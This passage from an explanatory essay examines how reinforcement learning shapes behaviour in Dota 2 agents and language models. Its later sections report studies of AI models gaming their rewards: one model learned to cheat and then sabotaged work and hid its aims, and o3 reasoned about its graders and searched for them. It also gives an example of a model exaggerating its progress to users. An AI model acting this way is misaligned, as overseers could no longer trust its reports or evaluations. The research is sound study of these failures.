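| Listener receives a random message instead | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| No training of the message output | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Replacing every message with a random one meant that agents could not benefit from what they said, but the messages they produced remained just as informative. Those messages became almost uninformative when messages and actions came from separate networks. The signals were therefore a by-product of the ordinary design, in which both came from the same internal layers. For an agent to choose good actions, those layers had to separate situations that called for different actions, so even an untrained message output tended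 to give different messages for different actions.

The listeners also had little to gain from the messages. Lowe and colleagues trained small networks to predict an agent's next action, and the networks were about as accurate without the agent's message as with it, because the payoffs already contained most of the information.

Cutting the link throughout training was important here. A quicker test would silence the messages after training and check whether the agents earned less reward. But Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks can fail simply because an input is unfamiliar, even if it never carried anything useful. Their own measure covers only the listener's next action, so it would miss a message whose effect came later. A creep block has to be judged by its much later effects, so a test of blocking needs to follow the whole fight.

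### A proposed test for creep blocking

The same methods could show why an agent blocks creeps in Dota 2. OpenAI has not reported this experiment, which is only a proposal. It uses the two-against-two game, because OpenAI saw the behaviour there, and the middle lane, where neither side has a built-in advantage.

The first step is to define a block. Researchers would mark a point near the hero's own first tower and record how many seconds later the first group of creeps passes it than in a game where no hero goes near them. They would need two baselines, a hero that moves at random and a hero that walks down the lane to the fight. A block could then be any delay longer than 95% of the delays the walking hero causes. An agent would count as a blocker if it blocked the creeps in more than half of, say, 200 test games against a fixed set of opponents. Researchers should choose these thresholds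 before training begins.

Every run would start from fresh random parameters, with the same network, inputs and amount of training. There would be four conditions:

1. The ordinary shaped reward plus a direct reward for delaying the creeps.
2. The ordinary shaped reward, with terms for things such as gold, experience and health but none for blocking.
3. A reward for winning or losing only, with a longer half-life so that the result still counts at the start of the game.
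4. The ordinary shaped reward in a modified game, where the two groups of creeps always meet at the same point whatever the heroes do.

To see what the fourth condition removes, suppose the groups start a distance L apart and walk towards each other at speed v. If a hero delays its own group by d seconds, then after t seconds that group has walked v × (t − d) and the enemy's has walked v × t. They meet when these distances add up to L, which puts the meeting point at

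distance from the hero's starting end = L/2 − v × d/2

A ten-second block therefore moves the fight towards the hero's tower by the distance a creep walks in five seconds. In the modified game, a group that reached the usual meeting point early would wait there, unable to fight or take damage. At a set time, late enough for even a well-blocked group to arrive, the game would arrange both groups in their normal formation and let them fight. Blocking would still slow the creeps, but it would no longer change where, when or in what order they fought. The same rule would have to apply to every later group, or the hero could benefit from blocking those instead.

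The main explanations predict different results:

| Why the agent blocks | Direct reward | Shaped reward | Winning only | Meeting point fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To get a better fight | Blocks | Blocks | May block, probably later | Does not block |
| A forgotten or accidental reward term pays for delay | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks only if winning can teach it | Blocks |
| By-product of how the hero moves | Blocks | Some delay | Depends on how it learns to move | Similar delay to the ordinary game |
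| Habit inherited from an earlier model | Blocks | Does not block | Does not block | Does not block |

The fixed meeting point is the decisive condition because it leaves the reward function unchanged. If agents block in the ordinary game but not in the modified one, any reward for the delay itself was too small to sustain the blocking, and the behaviour depended on something the agents gained from the better fight. Removing the gold and experience terms would be a much less specific test, because it would change nearly everything the agents learn.

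The direct reward checks whether the experiment works. If agents fail to block even when they are rewarded directly for it, the training is too short or the measurement is faulty, and we cannot interpret the other conditions. The win-or-lose condition tests whether an agent can learn to block from a much more distant reward, but a failure there would not be evidence that agents can't learn to block from gold.

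Ten runs in each condition would be a reasonable start. If eight of ten agents learned to block in the ordinary game and only one of ten in the modified game, a difference that large would arise by chance about 0.5% of the time. With only four runs in each condition, even a difference of three agents in the ordinary game to none in the modified game would arise by chance 14% of the time.

Researchers should also save checkpoints and record last hits, denies and damage alongside the delays. If heroes started blocking before they could do anything useful in the fight, blocking's advantage in the fight would be a poor explanation for why they learned it. Researchers could then test trained heroes that block by having the game hold the creeps back before the hero reaches them. A hero that blocks to move the fight should block less when the creeps are already late, and more when the game speeds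 them up. A hero with a fixed habit should block about as much in both cases. As with the pricing agents, an odd response could just reflect an unfamiliar situation, so this test should only supplement the training runs.

The result would be ambiguous if none of the ten agents blocked in the ordinary game. Blocking could still appear in up to 26% of runs, at the usual 95% confidence level, or it might need longer training. OpenAI's model could then have learned to block by chance, or it could have inherited the behaviour.

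If agents still blocked when the meeting point was fixed, the result would be just as hard to interpret. A reward term might be rewarding blocking by accident, but blocking could also be useful wherever the fight takes place, because a hero that walks slowly in front of its creeps arrives with protection behind it. Removing the reward terms one at a time would help to separate these explanations. If agents blocked less in the modified game but did not stop, a better location for the fight would probably be only part of the reason they block.

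Agents trained in the modified game might also be weaker players overall. If they landed fewer last hits even when placed in an ordinary fight, that weakness might explain why they failed to learn blocking. Researchers could compare agents from the two conditions at checkpoints where they were equally skilled, but those agents would have had different amounts of practice.

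## Does the question change for language models?

OpenAI Five began with random parameters, so it must have learned its behaviours by playing Dota 2. A language model already has behaviours when reinforcement learning begins, because its developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. The result is called a base model. The text includes worked solutions, arguments and corrections, so the model doesn't learn from scratch during reinforcement learning in the sense that OpenAI Five did. If a base model already checks its arithmetic in one answer out of a hundred, a reward for correct answers may only make it check more often.

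### DeepSeek's "aha moment"

The best-known case is R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with reinforcement learning on maths, coding and logic problems, skipping the usual step of first fine-tuning it on examples of good answers. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between special tags. Neither part measured how long the model reasoned or whether it checked its work.

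The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compared them:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all of them use the tags properly. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. GRPO has no value function and gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If the model writes "wait", corrects a mistake and reaches the right answer, training strengthens the "wait" as much as the final number.

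Suppose the model checked its work in three of the correct answers and three of the wrong ones. The six answers with a check have an average advantage of +0.58, and the ten without one average −0.35. Training would make checking more common, although the reward doesn't measure it. Checking is indirectly rewarded, as creep blocking is when it brings more gold.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, and its answers grew much longer. DeepSeek also counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and found that their number rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" and presented it as evidence that a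 model with the right incentives develops advanced strategies by itself.

The timing has another possible explanation. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it reports that both length and accuracy jumped at that point. Longer answers could account for part of the rise in reflective words such as "wait", so the model may use them more often without having discovered anything.

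DeepSeek acknowledged in an appendix that its base model's pre-training data contained a large amount of reasoning. The data included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek wrote that this exposure allowed the base model to generate plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. This claim is more modest than the one about the "aha moment", and later experiments support it better.

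R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which DeepSeek had neither rewarded nor wanted. DeepSeek suspected that the mixing came from the base model's training text, most of which was in those two languages. In a test on a smaller model, mixing increased as training went on, but adding a reward for keeping to one language stopped the increase. The extra reward slightly lowered the model's coding scores.

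### Self-correction before the reward

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 maths questions to see how it behaved before any reinforcement learning. It already reflected on its work fairly often, with phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking." R1-Zero, the model trained from it with reinforcement learning, did so more often, but more reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. This is some evidence against the idea that the reward strengthened reflection because it helped. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model may reflect most on hard questions, where it is also most often wrong. GRPO compares answers to the same question, and answers with more reflection could still have been right more often in that comparison.

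Liu and colleagues also found that the algorithm itself can make answers longer. The usual form of GRPO divides each answer's effect on training by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 therefore counts −0.0058 per token at 100 tokens, but only −0.00058 at 1,000. As a result, training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, whatever the reward is for. When Liu and colleagues removed this division and a related adjustment, wrong answers did not keep getting longer. Longer reasoning alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to think harder.

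*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) looked for the origin of self-correction even earlier. It gave models reasoning that led to a wrong answer and measured whether they could still reach the right one. Models showed this ability consistently during pre-training, long before anyone rewarded them for correct answers.

If reward mainly amplifies existing habits, models with different habits should respond differently to the same training. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two small base models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The task was Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of identical training Qwen solved about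 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

Before training, Qwen was already more likely to check results, abandon failing approaches, set intermediate goals and work backwards from the target. To find out whether these habits mattered, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on examples of them before repeating the reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen, even when all the examples ended in wrong answers, as long as they showed these habits. Examples with empty reasoning, or with filler of the same length, left Llama at around 30–35% accuracy.

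This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two model families, which differ in many ways besides their habits, because the researchers added the habits themselves. The reward also affected how much the model used each habit. When Llama started with all four habits from the examples, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. But the study used one kind of puzzle and small models, so it does not show that reward can never produce a new habit.

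*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tracks the word "wait" through the training of many open models. It examines 18 runs of reward-only training on base models that almost never used the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" remained nearly absent in 17 of the runs.

| Model after reward-only training | Accuracy on maths problems, before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after |
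|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → less than 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.9% → 76.0% | Less than 0.01 → 0 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | 71.2% → 79.0% | Less than 0.01 → 0.29 |
| OLMo-3-7B RL-Zero | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |

A model can pick up the word "wait" before reinforcement learning begins. OLMo-3, an open model with published training stages, used it about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after its main pre-training and 4.03 times after mid-training, a later stage whose text included examples of models thinking through problems. Reinforcement learning then more than doubled the rate. But when Kou and colleagues used a different training recipe on the same base model, the word did not become more common, so even amplification isn't automatic.

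In the one exception among the 18 runs, General-Reasoner's base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and training increased the rate more than a hundredfold. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in the base model, but they could not check its pre-training data. At such low rates, it is hard to distinguish amplifying a habit from creating one.

How often a model writes "wait" is a poor measure of what reward has taught it, because a model can check its work without announcing it. Gandhi and colleagues saw Qwen stop commenting on its attempts late in training and just try one solution after another. Kou and colleagues found that other phrases, such as "hold on" and "let me check", did not replace "wait", but they could not rule out silent checking.

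### Improvement from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further and removed the useful information from the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under several rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems. Before training, the model scored 49.4%.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
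|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: each answer had a 50% chance of a reward | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A random reward doesn't depend on anything the model does, so if a behaviour still becomes more common during training, its usefulness can't be the reason.

In this case, the behaviour was writing Python code as part of the reasoning, although the model could not run the code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers before training, and was much more accurate when it did. Under the random reward, the share rose to over 95%. Shao and colleagues then induced the behaviour directly by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised the model's accuracy by 15 points but lowered that of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct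 by about 22. Random rewards did not help most of the other model families they tested, which lacked an equally useful behaviour.

It is less clear why a random reward would strengthen any behaviour, since right and wrong answers both have an average advantage of zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, while one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. They argue that this favours what the model already tends to write. When they switched clipping off, the steady improvement disappeared, though individual runs still got better or worse by chance.

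Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected instead that Qwen had already seen the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none. They then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards produced steady gains.

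Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that the bias from clipping was too small for the model to learn anything useful from it. They also found that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models, which Qwen's memorisation of answers cannot explain. In their account, a stronger model produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance, so random rewards harm it less. *Mirage or Method?* (2025), however, found that random rewards helped Llama on only two of the tasks tested.

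Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the starting model from the effect of the answers it was trained on. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of pre-training and one from early in mid-training, and trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When they came from the later checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7, respectively. The difference between the checkpoints must come from the starting model, because everything else was identical. Leaked test questions can't fully explain it, since the problems were synthetic.

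Individual runs varied widely around the averages. In one of its 16 runs on the earlier checkpoint's answers, the later checkpoint went from 13.5% to 80%. Someone who saw only that run might think the model had discovered how to do arithmetic, and would have no reason to suspect that the reward was random.

There is also a simpler reason to doubt that the gains in Qwen represent new ability. A gain of 21.4 points from 49.4% brings the model to 70.8%, but Liu and colleagues got 69% from the same model without training, by leaving out the standard formatting around each question. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later post by Shao's team, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the model's score by 19.4%. The random reward may mostly have helped the model recover from an unsuitable prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made a related criticism of several papers, including the original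 by Shao's team, arguing that if training has improved a model's reasoning, the model should at least beat what good prompting achieves without training.

In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues state that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The cause remains unsettled because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate. The effect also doesn't always appear. In a November experiment, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) found that a random reward improved a Qwen maths model by only 0.65 points, which was not statistically significant. The model solved 25 problems it had previously failed, but failed 22 it had previously solved.

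Correct rewards still outperformed random ones in almost every comparison, and on clean problems they were the only ones that worked reliably. But a rise in some behaviour during training no longer shows that the reward favoured it. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers include a run with an uninformative reward as a control. DeepSeek did not report such a run for R1-Zero.

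### Where the goblins came from

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, April 2026) investigates why OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses, and the problem grew with later models.

OpenAI first found that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in responses from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose and whose instructions asked for playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

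OpenAI then audited the reward it had used to train this personality by comparing answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward tended to score the answers containing those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. Nobody at OpenAI had meant to reward goblins, but the way the reward scored style apparently favoured a particular kind of metaphor.

OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy instructions, but as creature words became more common with those instructions, they increased by almost the same proportion without them. OpenAI also described how later training could reinforce the habit. Developers often use a model's own answers as examples for later fine-tuning, so a model can learn to write about goblins from an earlier model's answers without being rewarded for it. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found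 many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

The case for the reward is good, but most of the evidence is correlational.

| Finding | Kind of evidence | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy personality produced most of the goblins | Correlation | Its instructions asked for playful language, and its users may have discussed different subjects |
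| Its reward favoured answers with creatures | Correlation, within the same task | Those answers may have been more playful in other ways too |
| Goblins also increased without the Nerdy instructions | Correlation during training | Another part of training may have encouraged both |
| Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking after OpenAI retired the personality | Intervention in the product | The Nerdy instructions, rather than the reward, may have been prompting them |
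| OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data | Two interventions at once | Either change could be responsible for any improvement |

OpenAI did not report separate results for the last two changes. GPT-5.5 doesn't help to separate their effects, because OpenAI started training it before finding the cause. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This shows that the habit could outlast the personality, but not whether the old reward or the old answers kept it going.

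Two more experiments would settle most of this. OpenAI could take answers that mention goblins, replace only the creature with something equally playful, and score both versions. If the originals scored higher, the reward was directly favouring the word itself by accident. OpenAI could also train four versions of a model: one with only the reward, one with only the filtered data, one with both, and one with neither. That would be expensive for a large model, but a small one might be enough.

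Even without these experiments, OpenAI's evidence is much better than the evidence it published about creep blocking. It had records of the answers, the scores and the training data, so it could look for a reward that favoured the habit.

### Misbehaviour that spreads

A language model can also learn to exploit its reward. When DeepSeek rewarded a model for answers that another model judged helpful, its reward kept rising while its performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning.

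Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, examined what else a model learns when it games its reward. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where it could use them. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to those tasks, for example by sabotaging work and hiding its aims, although no part of the reward function directly rewarded this behaviour.

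The researchers had told the model about the cheats, so the study does not show that it would have found them alone. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. This is the study's most useful result on the question of origins, because the rewarded act was the same with or without that instruction. How far the misbehaviour spread seems to have depended on what cheating meant in context, and a model can only have learned such meanings from text. A Dota 2 agent that starts from random parameters has not learned that cheating is wrong, so it has no basis for connecting one kind of cheating with another.

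In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a less dramatic change. They studied OpenAI's reasoning model o3 during a stage of training that came before any safety training and aimed only to improve its capabilities. The model increasingly reasoned about how its work would be graded or monitored, even when the task did not mention this. They call this reasoning metagaming. In tests of whether the model behaved well under pressure, the share of responses in which it recognised this kind of test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained it on such tests.

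In a test where the model had an incentive to falsify records, metagaming became steadily more common while its reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. The model also began to search its surroundings for a grader more often. In a test about seeking power, its rate of bad behaviour changed little overall, so thinking about the grader did not necessarily make it behave worse.

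Schoen and Nitishinskaya believe that metagaming helps models get reward in many tasks. That would make it an indirectly rewarded behaviour, since a model that guesses what a grader checks can often score higher. But they compared checkpoints from training and did not remove the reward or make guessing useless. Newer models have shown the same increase in metagaming, which makes a one-off accident unlikely but does not identify the cause. Metagaming might also be a by-product of models getting better at reasoning about situations in general.

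They also ran some of Anthropic's tests for wider misbehaviour on this model and found none. This does not contradict Anthropic's result, because this model rarely succeeded in exploiting its reward during the training they studied, while Anthropic's model had learned to cheat regularly.

Later safety training had mixed effects. In a test with an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of responses by the time OpenAI released o3. In the test about falsifying records, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the falsification also almost disappeared. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model had acquired better motives or had just stopped writing these thoughts down.

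### Seeking reward or repeating habits?

Researchers disagree about what these findings show about the models. One view is that a model trained this way tries to get reward, so it works out what the grader will reward and adjusts its behaviour accordingly, even in situations its training never covered. The other view is that the model repeats habits that earned reward during training, whether or not they still do. The CoinRun agent that ran past its coin had a habit of this kind.

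A model that seeks approval and a model with habits that won approval can look the same during training, while those habits are still rewarded, but they can behave differently when circumstances change. For example, a programming model might often exaggerate how much of a task it has finished because graders used to believe it. The user then explains that they will check everything and would rather hear about failures. If the model was seeking approval, it should now report its failures, but if it was exaggerating out of habit, it may agree with the user and then exaggerate again.

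People who favour the habit explanation point to this sort of stubbornness in everyday use. They add that a model that constantly pursued a grader's approval would be far less useful than current models, because it would waste time on tactics that worked in training but obviously can't work for a real user. The goblins also fit the habit explanation, because they turned up where the reward had never applied, and a model calculating how to please a grader would have had no reason to include them there.

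The opposing evidence comes mostly from models that respond to incentives. In one test that Schoen and Nitishinskaya used, OpenAI told the model that it would not be released if it scored above a certain level. In a second version, it would not be released if it scored below that level. Reasoning about being tested increased during training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose. A fixed habit of mentioning tests should have appeared in both. However, the incentive concerned the model's release, not a reward, so the result shows sensitivity to consequences in general.

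Some of the disagreement is about how often models act from habit and how often they adapt to what they predict a grader will reward. Supporters of the habit explanation accept that models sometimes adapt in this way, and their critics do not claim that models always do. A model may also be more likely to look for loopholes when a task resembles a test with an obvious score, and less likely when it is hard to guess what the grader will reward. A model's reasoning will not always show which explanation is right, because it may mention a reward that did not influence the model or omit one that did.

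A better experiment would give a model the same request many times and change only what it believes about the grader. For example, it could learn in half the trials that the grader prefers long answers, and in the other half that the grader prefers short ones. If the model's answers followed the grader's preference at the user's expense, that would be evidence of seeking reward. If they stayed the same, habit or a real attempt to help the user would be a more likely explanation. The experimenters could distinguish between those two by also changing what the user wants.
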